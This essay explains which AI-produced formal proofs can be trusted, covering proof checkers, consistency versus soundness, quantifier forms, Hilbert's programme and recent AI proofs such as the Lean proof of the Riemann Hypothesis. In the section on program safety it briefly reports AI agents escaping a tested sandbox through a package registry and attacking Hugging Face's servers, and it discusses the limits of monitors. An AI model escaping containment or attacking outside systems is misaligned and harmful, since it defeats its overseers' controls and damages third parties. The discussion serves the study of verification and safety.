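# Which outputs of AI formal reasoning can be trusted without independent checking?

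## What a formal proof shows, and what it leaves to trust

A formal proof is a finite text in which every line either is an axiom (a statement accepted at the outset) or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer program can check it line by line. Logicians have studied formal proofs since the late nineteenth century, but mostly as objects of theory, because an ordinary page of mathematics grows enormously when someone writes out every step. Proof assistants, programs for writing and checking formal proofs, made it practical to write them in full. AI systems now produce formal proofs too long for any person to read.

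In the best-known case, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Instead of a conventional paper, he released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he conceded that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. One day after the announcement, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Nobody had read it in the usual sense. Their confidence rested largely on the output of several programs, so it matters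 exactly what those programs checked.

### Formal systems and their proofs

A formal system, or theory, consists of axioms and rules of inference. It may have infinitely many axioms, but a program must be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A program can therefore also decide whether any given finite sequence of formulas is a proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains.

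Robinson arithmetic, a very weak system, is enough for an example. It has seven axioms about zero, addition, multiplication and the successor of a number, which a stroke marks: 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2. Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, from the second of these axioms, with 0′ for x and 0 for y.
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, from the first, with 0′ for x.
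3. 0′ + 0′ = 0″, from line 1, with the right side of line 2 in place of the left.

A program can check this proof by comparing the shapes of its formulas, without any information about what "+" means. If someone had written 0″ on the right of line 2, the check would fail there.

Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC are stronger systems that matter more in practice. PA, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, adds induction to Robinson arithmetic. Induction is the principle that if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is far stronger than PA and suffices for all ordinary mathematics. Lean uses a different kind of system, a type theory, but the same definition applies to it.

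Suber points out in *Gödel's Proof* that systems of this kind have a mechanical test for whether a text is a proof, but usually none for whether a statement is provable. A checker given a finished text therefore always reaches a yes or a no, while a program searching for a proof may run forever, and its user may never know whether to keep waiting. AI systems have changed how proofs are found, but proofs are still checked the same way.

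### Why the author of a proof does not matter to the check

The check examines only the text of the proof. If every line passes, the last line follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof, or why. An AI model may produce thousands of flawed arguments before it finds a good one, but the check rejects them. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) gives this as the reason a mathematician can trust a result that a model helped to produce.

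Large projects have already relied on the fact that Lean's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers settled all 22,028,942 possible implications between 4,694 simple algebraic laws. They wrote some of the proofs by hand and left many more to automated provers. Human moderators could never have reviewed that many claims, so the organisers required every contribution to be checked in Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says Lean relieves a "trust bottleneck" that exists because no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says there that mathematicians most like being able to use it to work with people they have never met.

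A language model is statistical, whereas a proof checker applies explicit rules literally. This difference answers the objection, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* takes up, that it is circular for one computer to check another's work. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe a design in which a small trusted kernel, the part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects finished proofs, checks proofs that nobody has to trust.

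A proof's origin can still matter after the proof has been checked. In an exchange on a Lean forum, Chow and Tao (2025) disagreed about how much. Timothy Chow held that origin is irrelevant once someone has properly vetted the argument, while Terence Tao answered that the human way of proving a theorem produces more than the final text. Both can be right, because Chow was discussing whether the theorem holds and Tao was discussing what else mathematicians gain from proving it. A hostile author is a more practical worry, because they could attack things other than the proof. According to the Lean reference manual, one of its checks requires that the formal statement mean what its readers take it to mean and that whoever wrote the imported libraries not be "very cunningly malicious". A judge who distrusts the source can therefore ignore that distrust while the checker runs, but should recall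 it when reading the statement and deciding which files to load.

### Provable, true, consistent, sound

People often run these four words together, and most mistakes about what a formal proof shows begin there.

A statement is provable only relative to a formal system. For example, the three lines above are a proof of "1 + 1 = 2" in Robinson arithmetic. Every statement is provable in some system, because it can be adopted as an axiom, so readers learn little from "there is a formal proof" unless they know which system is meant.

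A statement of arithmetic is *true* if it holds for the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, regardless of what any formal system proves. For example, "0 + x = x for every x" is true. Robinson arithmetic proves each case (0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, and so on) but not the general statement, because it lacks induction. PA proves the general statement in a few lines.

A formal system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Adding the axiom 0 = 0′, which says that zero is its own successor, makes Robinson arithmetic inconsistent, because one of its seven original axioms says that zero is not the successor of anything. Under the ordinary rules of logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, so a flawless proof in such a system is no evidence for its conclusion.

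A system is also called *sound* if it proves no false sentence about the ordinary natural numbers. A sound system is consistent, because one half of any contradiction is false, but a consistent system can be unsound. Oxford University Press' *The consistency of inconsistency claims* calls consistency a much weaker condition than truth. For example, Robinson arithmetic cannot prove that 0 + x = x for every number x, so adding the axiom "for some number x, 0 + x is not x" creates no contradiction, even though the axiom is false. The enlarged system proves that an exception exists, but it also proves for each particular number, such as 0, 1 or 2, that it is not an exception. A checker would be right to accept all these proofs, because they are valid in that system.

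### "This program halts" and "this program never halts"

The damage an unsound system can do depends on the logical form of the claim, because the two basic forms differ in what a finite calculation can settle.

Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. "This program halts" is a Σ1 ("sigma-one") claim, which says that some number passes a check that a program can run. If the claim is true, the even number at which the program stops is a *witness*, and anyone who has it can test it in finite time without relying on a proof. "This program never halts" is a Π1 ("pi-one") claim, which says that every number passes such a check. For this program, the claim is equivalent to Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. The conjecture would be refuted if the program halted, but running it for any length of time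 without a halt would not prove the conjecture.

That asymmetry also appears within formal systems. When a Π1 claim is false, some number is an exception, and even Robinson arithmetic can verify this by a finite calculation. This is why some claims require less of a system than others. It also makes *1-consistency* useful. This condition lies between consistency and soundness, and a system meets it if it proves no false Σ1 claim. Robinson arithmetic with its imaginary exception is consistent but not 1-consistent.

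Both forms occur in a result that Bolan and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their project. The Busy Beaver Challenge, another volunteer effort, determined that the greatest number of steps a five-state Turing machine (a minimal idealised computer) can take before halting is 47,176,870. Anyone can run the machine that takes this many steps and confirm that it halts. But to show that no machine halts later, the volunteers had to prove that every machine still running after that point never halts. They analysed about 180 million machines and completed the formal proof in Coq, another proof assistant.

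### What a system cannot establish about itself

Much depends on the formal system, but the system cannot certify itself. In 1931 Kurt Gödel announced his second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem applies to PA, ZFC and every stronger formal system.

"PA is consistent" counts as a statement of arithmetic because we can code texts as numbers. It is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts. The program generates every finite text in turn, tests whether it is a PA proof of 0 = 0′, and stops if it finds one.

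The second incompleteness theorem concerns what one system proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the theorem does not stop mathematicians from establishing a system's consistency by other convincing means. For instance, ZFC proves that PA is consistent, but this raises the question of whether ZFC is consistent. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, observes that no system weaker than ZFC can prove ZFC consistent, and asks readers to explain why a proof in a stronger system would hardly reassure someone who doubts ZFC.

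The same chapter points out that an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so a system's proof of its own consistency would be worthless as evidence even if Gödel had been wrong. Because he was right, an AI system that produced a valid ZFC proof of the usual sentence for "ZFC is consistent" would have shown that ZFC is inconsistent. This result depends on how consistency is expressed. Logicians know of artificial ways to express it, one of them based on a definition of provability by J. Barkley Rosser, that do let a system prove a sentence labeled as its own consistency, so a judge who looked only at the label could be badly misled.

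Gödel's theorem also gives examples, at any strength, of theories that are consistent but unsound. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA creates no contradiction.

### The questions in order

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That covers one way to fail and omits two others. The formal statement might not have been the Riemann Hypothesis, and the axioms might have been inconsistent. Neither is likely in this case, but with an obscure claim in an unfamiliar system either might be the main danger. A careful judge would put five questions to any claim that arrives with a formal proof:

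1. What logical form does the claim have? It may be a "halts" claim, a "never halts" claim, or something more complex such as "for every x there is a y that passes the check".
2. What does that form require of the system? Consistency is enough for some forms, while others need 1-consistency or more.
3. Does the system meet the requirement? By Gödel's theorem, the evidence has to come from outside the system.
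4. Is the submitted text really a proof in that system?
5. Is the statement it proves the one that people meant?

Checking the form of a claim first saves work, because the form is easy to identify and determines how much one has to believe about the axioms. If the claim is that some program halts and the AI has supplied the number of steps, a judge with a fast enough computer can run the program and skip the rest of the list, except for checking that it is the right program.

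The Lean and Mathlib communities based their verdict on four criteria, all of which concern the last two questions. They established that the library compiles, that several checkers accept the exported proof, that Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct, and that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly that statement. They came closest to the third question when they remarked, as Mint also reported, that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Such a proof helps guard against programming errors, but it also rests on axioms. To show that Lean's logic is consistent, it would need axioms that go beyond what Lean's logic can prove.

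Even an honest author can get the fifth question wrong. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated solution to a famous problem about fluid motion, with both a prose write-up and a Lean proof. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two do not correspond, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but the check covered only the code, so it did not guarantee that the write-up was correct.

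### Three senses of "without independent checking"

Someone who accepts an AI's claim without independent checking may be leaving out any of three things, and the risks are different.

The mildest omission is *not testing the conclusion*, where the judge runs the proof through a checker but doesn't separately test whether the claim is true. This is unavoidable for a "never halts" claim, since no finite test could confirm it. For a "halts" claim with a witness of manageable size, the judge skips a test that could make the proof unnecessary. The judge must still trust the checker, the system and the match between the formal statement and the intended one.

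A judge may also accept a claim *without rerunning the proof*, on someone's word that it passed. Nearly everyone who now believes the Riemann Hypothesis because of Alpöge's code takes the word of the dozens of people who compiled it and obtained the same exported proof, and of those who ran the checkers. This is much better than relying on Anthropic alone. The proof is public, and a patient sceptic can repeat the work.

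A proof requires the most trust when the judge does not see it at all. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered it. Until the committee reported, outsiders had only the company's word and their own view of its record. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code, which let outsiders check the formal proof for themselves. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the prose proof stayed private and that the committee did not claim to understand it fully.

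An AI system that uses another's results may face this last situation all the time. *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, an online essay, describes an AI watching a theorem prover that displays statements once it has established them, but not their proofs. On one natural reading of "established", the AI cannot use these statements, even though the prover reasons exactly as the AI does.

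## Which claims need only a consistent system, and which need more

Suppose an AI submits a proof in a formal system that few people have studied, and the judge assumes only that the formal system is consistent. If the proof is of Fermat's Last Theorem, that assumption is enough to conclude that the theorem is true. But because a claim that some program eventually halts has a different logical form, it may be false even if every line of its proof is correct.

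### Counting quantifiers

We can find a claim's form by writing it as a series of quantifiers (phrases like "for every number" and "there is a number"), followed by a check that a program can always complete. The form depends on how often the quantifiers switch from one kind to the other.

Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind form a single block. Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that one number can code a pair of numbers, so "there is an x and there is an s" amounts to "there is a pair". Quantifiers with a fixed limit don't count, because a program can check the cases one by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* gives an example from the mathematician David Hilbert. For a particular large prime p, "there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1" only abbreviates a long list of alternatives.

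A claim is Σ if its first block is "there is" and Π if its first block is "for every", and the subscript gives the number of blocks. The twin prime conjecture says that for every n there is a prime p above n such that p + 2 is also prime. It has two blocks and begins with "for every", so it is Π2. Negating a claim swaps every quantifier for the other kind and reverses the check, so "There are only finitely many twin primes" is Σ2.

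A claim can also be written in any higher form by adding quantifiers that don't change its meaning. The useful form is the lowest one a judge can find, and finding it sometimes takes mathematical work.

### Why consistency makes every Π1 theorem true

If a consistent system that contains Robinson arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true. If it were false, some even number N above 2 would not be the sum of two primes. A program could confirm this by checking that each of the finitely many pairs of numbers that add up to N includes a number that isn't prime. Robinson arithmetic can reproduce this calculation as a proof, so the system would prove that N is an exception. But the system also proves that there are no exceptions, so it would be inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

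The same argument that works for Goldbach works for any theorem of the form "every number passes check C", where C is a check that a program can run. If the theorem is false, some number n fails C, and a finite calculation shows the failure. Robinson arithmetic is Σ1-complete, meaning that it proves every true Σ1 claim, including the result of every finite calculation. The system therefore proves both "n fails C" and "every number passes C", which is a contradiction.

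Conversely, an inconsistent system proves everything, including false Π1 claims such as 0 = 1, as lecture notes from the University of Birmingham point out. So a system that contains Robinson arithmetic is consistent if and only if it proves no false Π1 claim. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) gives a one-sentence proof, and Raatikainen (2011), in *Inconsistency of P*, states the equivalence for all Σ1-complete theories.

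The system must include Robinson arithmetic because a consistent system without it can prove a false Π1 claim. For example, a system whose only axiom is "every number equals 0" is consistent, because it cannot prove that 1 differs from 0, but its axiom is a false Π1 claim. Ordinary foundational systems such as PA, ZFC and Lean's type theory contain enough arithmetic, but a judge should check this for a system that an AI has designed for a particular task.

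Consistency also does not guarantee that a system will prove every true Π1 claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the sentence Gödel constructed for his first incompleteness theorem, which the system can neither prove nor refute, is a purely universal sentence of arithmetic.

### Program safety is a Π1 claim

Much of what people want to know about software has this form. Kang and Kim express the safety of a program P as the claim that, for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps does not violate P's specification. The limit on steps guarantees that each check ends. A successful attack is a witness for the opposite claim, which is Σ1.

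No number of passed tests establishes a Π1 claim. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment in which it ran its agents in July 2026, but the agents combined several unknown vulnerabilities, escaped through the environment's package registry, and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Kang and Kim prove that an AI's failure to find an attack is not conclusive, however good the AI is at finding them. Their proof covers any automatic procedure that tries a limited number of inputs on each program and then reports either a violation or "none found". Its reports of violations are always right, but "none found" must be wrong for infinitely many programs. If it were wrong for only finitely many, someone could list those programs in a table, correct the reports, and have a method that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, which is impossible.

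Such a method would also decide which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. If an arbitrary harmless computation runs before a program known to misbehave, the combination misbehaves exactly when the computation halts. The testing procedure must therefore clear infinitely many unsafe programs, however capable the AI that chooses the inputs.

Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, which could in principle all be checked. Kang and Kim accept this but answer that n is in the billions, so in practice the defender is no better off than with infinitely many states. They also consider a monitor that watches a program and blocks forbidden steps. It works only if every way out passes through it, and when nobody can list the ways out, the claim that they all do is another Π1 claim.

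A proof can cover all the cases, usually by using an *invariant*, which is a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step of the program, and rules out a violation. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0, each step adds 2, and the bad state is 7. The property "the counter is even" is true at 0, stays true when 2 is added, and excludes 7. By induction, the counter never reaches 7.

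If an AI supplies a proof of this kind, the judge can accept the safety claim by assuming only that the system is consistent, which the system itself cannot prove. The advantage, according to Kang and Kim, is that each new program brings a new safety claim, while every proof in the system relies on the same consistency claim, which people may have studied for a century. The proof is about a mathematical model of the program, so someone must still check that the model matches what is actually running.

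### Hilbert's programme

The idea that consistency suffices for checkable universal claims goes back to Hilbert. In the early 1920s, L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl criticized mathematicians for reasoning about infinite collections as if they were complete. Hilbert wanted to keep this reasoning, so he proposed to write all of mathematics as a formal system and then prove the system consistent by "finitary" methods too elementary for the critics to reject.

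Hilbert (1927), in *The Foundations of Mathematics*, distinguished real propositions from ideal ones. An equation such as 1 + 3 = 3 + 1 is real, because anyone can verify it by writing out strokes and comparing them. Formulas that go beyond statements that can be checked this way are ideal, and Hilbert held that they mean nothing in themselves. Mathematicians still need them. Nobody can try every number, so without ideal propositions one couldn't even say that 1 + a = a + 1 either holds for every number or fails for some number. Elsewhere he compared ideal propositions to imaginary numbers, which help prove facts about ordinary numbers. He set one "indispensable" condition for using ideal propositions, which was a proof that adding them produces no contradiction.

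According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilbert saw that such a consistency proof would also turn ideal derivations of general finitary propositions into finitary proofs. Suppose ideal methods derive an equation about all numbers, and the equation fails for some particular number. Substituting that number gives a derivation of a false equation, while a calculation proves its negation. A consistent system cannot prove both. This is the same argument as for Goldbach's conjecture, and it covers what logicians today usually call the Π1 claims.

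Weyl complained that Hilbert wanted to secure the consistency of analysis and not its truth. This complaint doesn't apply to Π1 claims, because for them consistency is enough to guarantee truth. It is valid for claims of more complex logical form, and it applies equally to anyone who accepts such a theorem from an AI merely because the axioms seem consistent.

Hilbert and his assistants planned to prove consistency by a specific method. Their formal system had terms of the form ε(A), each standing for some object that has the property A, if anything has it. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026), which uses first-order arithmetic as its example, describes how they aimed to replace these terms so that a derivation in the full system became one in the finitary part. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ended the plan, because nearly everyone came to accept that it rules out a finitary consistency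 proof. Shortly after Gödel's discovery, John von Neumann showed that an existing consistency proof by Wilhelm Ackermann, one of Hilbert's collaborators, was flawed.

Gödel's first theorem led to a dispute about what Hilbert's programme required. Craig Smoryński argued that the theorem alone defeats the programme, because it shows that ideal mathematics proves general finitary statements that finitary mathematics cannot. Michael Detlefsen replied that ideal mathematics only has to avoid proving false real statements. Whatever Hilbert intended, Detlefsen's condition is the one that matters to a judge of AI proofs, because the judge hopes that a powerful system will prove things that weaker ones can't, and wants assurance only that those things are true.

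### What 1-consistency adds

The argument for Π1 claims does not extend to Σ1 claims. If a system wrongly proves that some even number above 2 is *not* the sum of two primes, no finite calculation contradicts it. The system can prove that 4, 6, 8 and so on are each the sum of two primes without ruling out a later exception, so it can remain consistent, like Robinson arithmetic with its imaginary exception.

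By definition, a 1-consistent system proves no false Σ1 claim. Any Π2 claim it proves is also true. For example, if the system proves that for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n, then it also proves that there is a pair above each particular number, such as 0 or a million. Each of these theorems is a Σ1 claim, so each is true. There is therefore a pair above every number, which is the twin prime conjecture.

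A system is 1-consistent exactly when every Π2 claim it proves is true. Suppose a 1-consistent system proves the Π2 claim "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a program can check R. Then for each number k it also proves "there is a y such that R(k, y)". By 1-consistency such a y exists for each k, so the Π2 claim is true. Conversely, a system that proves no false Π2 claim is 1-consistent, because every Σ1 claim becomes Π2 if one puts an unused "for every x" in front of it. *Doubly partially conservative sentences* (2025) uses both directions of this equivalence to work with a reflection principle, a sentence stating that every Π2 theorem of a given system is true.

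Someone who asks for a proof that a sorting program works normally wants two claims proved. "Whenever the program stops, the list is in order" is Π1, so consistency is enough. "The program stops on every list" is Π2 and requires 1-consistency. The user needs the second claim as well because a program that never stopped would satisfy the first.

Kang and Kim write that a Lean proof depends on the consistency of Lean's type theory if the theorem is Π1 and on its soundness otherwise. Soundness is enough, but a judge can assume less for theorems about halting.

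### Paris and Harrington's theorem about colourings

In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington published a theorem that gives 1-consistency a concrete mathematical meaning.

The background is Ramsey's theorem, which many people know from the puzzle of showing that any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. If we colour each pair red when the two people know each other and blue when they don't, there must be three people whose pairs all have the same colour. The general theorem allows more colours, larger groups, and subsets of any fixed size in place of pairs.

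Paris and Harrington added the requirement that the number of members in the group, now a set of numbers, be greater than its smallest element. For example, {3, 7, 8, 20} qualifies because it has four members and its smallest element is 3, but {5, 9, 12} does not. The Paris–Harrington principle is the claim that for all k, m and n there is an N such that, however one colours the n-element subsets of {0, …, N − 1} with k colours, some set with at least m members meets the requirement and has all its n-element subsets in one colour.

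For given k, m, n and N there are only finitely many colourings, so a program can check them all. The principle is therefore Π2. It is true, although PA cannot prove it. *Independence in Arithmetic* (2019), which gives a new proof of the theorem, notes that the principle is proved true in ZFC or another theory strong enough to reason about the ordinary numbers as a whole. Each case with k, m and n fixed is a true Σ1 claim, so even Robinson arithmetic can prove it if we ignore the length of the proof, as Freund observes in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* (2016).

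The thesis *Some Problems in Logic* (2019) proves that the principle is equivalent to the Σ1 reflection principle for PA, which states that PA is 1-consistent. One half of the equivalence is easy to follow in the version where m is n + 1. For each fixed subset size n, PA proves that a suitable N exists for every number of colours. If the principle failed for, say, subsets of size 9 and four colours, PA would have proved a false Σ1 theorem, namely that a suitable N exists in that case. So if PA is 1-consistent, the principle holds in every case. The separate proofs for sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on cannot be combined within PA into one proof of the whole principle. The other half of the equivalence is harder, and is the reason PA cannot prove the principle.

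Anyone who assumes that PA is 1-consistent is thus committed to a specific and strong claim about colouring finite sets. With three colours, the smallest N that works grows so fast that it eventually exceeds every function that PA can prove to be defined for all numbers. *Some Problems in Logic* also reports that PA would still fail to prove the principle if every true Π1 sentence, including "PA is consistent", were added as an axiom. So adding every true claim of the form "this program never halts" would not let PA prove its own 1-consistency.

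### Σ2 and Π3 claims

The next form up, Σ2, includes the claim that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. It is false exactly when there is a starting number for which every number of steps fails to reach 1.

Suppose an ω-consistent system proves the denial, that some starting number never reaches 1. By the definition of ω-consistency, there must be some number s for which the system does not prove "s reaches 1". But if s did reach 1, a finite calculation would show that, and the system would prove it. Therefore s never reaches 1 and the denial is true, though the argument does not identify s.

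A worked solution from the University of Oxford gives the general version. Suppose an ω-consistent system proves "there is an x such that every y satisfies R(x, y)". Then there is a number n for which the system does not refute "every y satisfies R(n, y)". If that statement were false, it would have a counterexample, which the system would prove, thereby refuting the statement. So the statement is true, and n is the required x.

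Π3 claims follow from Σ2 claims just as Π2 claims followed from Σ1 claims. A Π3 theorem begins with "for every z", and for each particular z the system proves a Σ2 claim, which is true by the previous argument. *On Godel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (2022) states as a corollary that every Π3 sentence that an ω-consistent theory proves is true.

ω-consistency does not guarantee that the Σ3 sentences a system proves are true. Georg Kreisel found an ω-consistent theory that proves a false Σ3 sentence, and *A question about ω-consistent theories* (Isaacson 2009) gives a short account of it. Let S be a sound system of arithmetic. Gödel's methods give a sentence K that is true exactly when S + K, the system S with K added as an axiom, is ω-inconsistent. If S + K were ω-inconsistent, K would be true and S + K would be sound. But every sound system of arithmetic is ω-consistent, which is a contradiction.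 Therefore S + K is ω-consistent, and it proves K, which is false.

K states that a system is ω-inconsistent, which means that *there is* a property P, with a proof that some number has it, such that *for every* number n *there is* a proof that n lacks it. This statement has three blocks of quantifiers, starting with "there is", so K is Σ3.

### The general rule

ω-consistency is an odd condition in this company. It concerns only which things a system proves together, and Gödel used it in 1931 because it let him avoid talking about truth. For the higher forms it is simpler to ask directly for the truth that one needs. Call a system Σn-sound if it proves no false Σn claim, and Πn-sound if it proves no false Πn claim. The rule is then that *a system is Σn-sound exactly when it is Π(n+1)-sound*.

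A system is Σn-sound exactly when every Π(n+1) claim it proves is true. Suppose a Σn-sound system proves a Π(n+1) claim, "for every x, φ(x)", where φ(x) is Σn. Then it proves φ(k) for each number k. Each φ(k) is true by Σn-soundness, so the original claim is true. In the other direction, adding an idle quantifier turns any Σn claim into a Π(n+1) claim, so a system that proves no false Π(n+1) claim proves no false Σn claim.

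With n = 1, this is the result about 1-consistency and Π2 claims. With n = 0, the claims are plain calculations, with no unlimited quantifiers. A consistent system that contains Robinson arithmetic gets all of these right, so by the rule its Π1 theorems are true. The initial "for every" never requires a further assumption about the system, because a system that proves a universal claim also proves each instance. An initial "there is" does require one, because a system may prove that a number with some property exists without proving that any particular number has it.

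Beklemishev (2013), in *Positive provability logic for uniform reflection principles*, describes the same levels in terms of consistency. He calls a system n-consistent if adding every true Σ(n+1) sentence to it leaves it consistent. This is equivalent to Π(n+1)-soundness. If a system proves a false Π(n+1) sentence, the negation of that sentence is a true Σ(n+1) sentence, so adding it produces a contradiction. Conversely, if adding the true Σ(n+1) sentences produces a contradiction, the proof uses only finitely many of them. The original system therefore proves the negation of their conjunction, which is a false Π(n+1) sentence. At level 0, n-consistency is plain consistency, because Robinson arithmetic already proves every true Σ1 sentence and adding them changes nothing.

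*Godel-Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non-Recursively Enumerable Theories* (2015) uses "n-consistent" for a restricted form of ω-consistency. For systems containing Robinson arithmetic, this agrees with Beklemishev's definition when n is 0, 1 or 2. When n is 3 or more, the definitions differ, and only Beklemishev's guarantees that Σn theorems are true. If an AI system reports that a theory is "3-consistent", the judge has to ask which definition it used.

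Soundness at one level of the hierarchy does not imply soundness at the next. If we add all the true Πn sentences to a sound system, the enlarged system still fails to prove some true Π(n+1) sentence γ, by a generalisation of Gödel's theorem. The original system plus the denial of γ is therefore consistent with every true Πn sentence, so it is Σn-sound. But it proves the denial of γ, which is a false Σ(n+1) sentence. Evidence that a system is reliable at one level therefore cannot by itself show that it is reliable at the next.

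### Real claims, sorted by form

For each claim, the table gives the lowest form that is easy to find and a condition on the system that proves it. If a system containing Robinson arithmetic meets that condition and proves the claim, the claim is true.

| Claim | Form | Reason | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldbach's conjecture | Π1 | For every even number above 2, a program can try all pairs of smaller primes | Consistency |
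| Fermat's Last Theorem | Π1 | For all positive a, b, c and every n above 2, a program can test whether aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ | Consistency |
| Riemann hypothesis | Π1 | It is equivalent to an inequality about each whole number | Consistency |
| A program never reaches a bad state | Π1 | For every input and number of steps, a program can check the run | Consistency |
| Refutation of Goldbach's conjecture | Σ1 | There is an even number above 2 for which all pairs fail | 1-consistency |
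| A program halts on a given input | Σ1 | There is a number of steps after which it has stopped | 1-consistency |
| A program halts on every input | Π2 | For every input there is such a number of steps | 1-consistency |
| Collatz conjecture | Π2 | For every starting number there is a number of steps that leads to 1 | 1-consistency |
| Twin prime conjecture | Π2 | For every n there is a pair of twin primes above n | 1-consistency |
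| P ≠ NP | Π2 | For every program and time limit there is a puzzle that defeats the program | 1-consistency |
| Disproof of the Collatz conjecture | Σ2 | There is a starting number for which every number of steps fails | Σ2-soundness, or ω-consistency |
| A computable sequence of fractions converges | Π3 | For every margin there is a point after which all terms lie within that margin of one another | Σ2-soundness, or ω-consistency |
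| A program halts on all but finitely many inputs | Σ3 | There is a bound such that for every input above it there is a number of steps | Σ3-soundness |

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no efficient program solves certain puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. A program is efficient if its running time is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of the puzzle's length. For a particular program, time limit and formula, one can run the program up to the limit and compare its answer with the result of trying all the values. The conjecture is that for every program and every such limit, there is a formula on which the program answers wrongly or runs out of time. This statement has two blocks of quantifiers, "for every" followed by "there is", so it is Π2. The opposite claim, P = NP, is Σ2, so trusting a bare proof of it requires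 more of the system than trusting a proof of P ≠ NP.

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated as a Π1 claim, although its usual statement concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers and has no quantifiers over whole numbers. Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that the hypothesis is true exactly when σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · log H for every whole number n, where σ(n) is the sum of n's divisors and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A program can test each n by calculating the right side precisely enough, as a Π1 claim requires.

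A judge who relies on this must use the equivalence in both directions. Suppose a system proves the Riemann hypothesis in its usual form, as Lean does with Alpöge's proof. If the system also proves that the hypothesis implies the inequality, then it proves the inequality, and the inequality is true if the system is consistent. To conclude that the hypothesis itself is true, the judge also needs the implication from the inequality to the hypothesis, and must accept it on grounds that don't depend on the doubtful system. The system's own proof of the equivalence isn't enough, because a system that proves a claim also trivially proves that the claim is equivalent to 0 = 0, even when the claim is not a simple calculation.

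### Claims with no arithmetical form

Some claims about real numbers or sets cannot be treated this way, because their quantifiers range over objects that natural numbers cannot code. The standard example is Georg Cantor's continuum hypothesis, that every infinite set of points on a line can be matched one to one either with the whole numbers or with the entire line. Hilbert wrote the hypothesis as a formula only about functions from numbers to numbers. There are more such functions than natural numbers, so "for every function" is a different kind of quantifier from "for every number". The hypothesis is therefore not a Σn or Πn claim, and no Σn-soundness condition applies to it directly.

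Even complete arithmetical soundness does not guarantee that a system's claims outside arithmetic are true. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that, if ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute nor prove the continuum hypothesis, so adding either the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC creates no contradiction. Their methods also show that the two enlarged systems prove exactly the same sentences of arithmetic. If ZFC is arithmetically sound, so are both enlarged systems, although one proves the hypothesis and the other proves its negation.

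A formal proof of such a claim shows that it follows from the axioms. To call it true, a judge must also have reasons to accept those axioms as statements about sets. But if an AI system assumed the continuum hypothesis to prove an arithmetical claim such as Goldbach's conjecture, the judge wouldn't need an opinion about the hypothesis. The conjecture is Π1, so it would be enough for the axioms and the hypothesis to be consistent together.

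## What a consistent but unsound system gets right and wrong

A standard example in logic of a consistent system that proves falsehoods is U, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". U is a useful example because we can say exactly what it gets right among the simplest claims.

### PA plus "PA is inconsistent"

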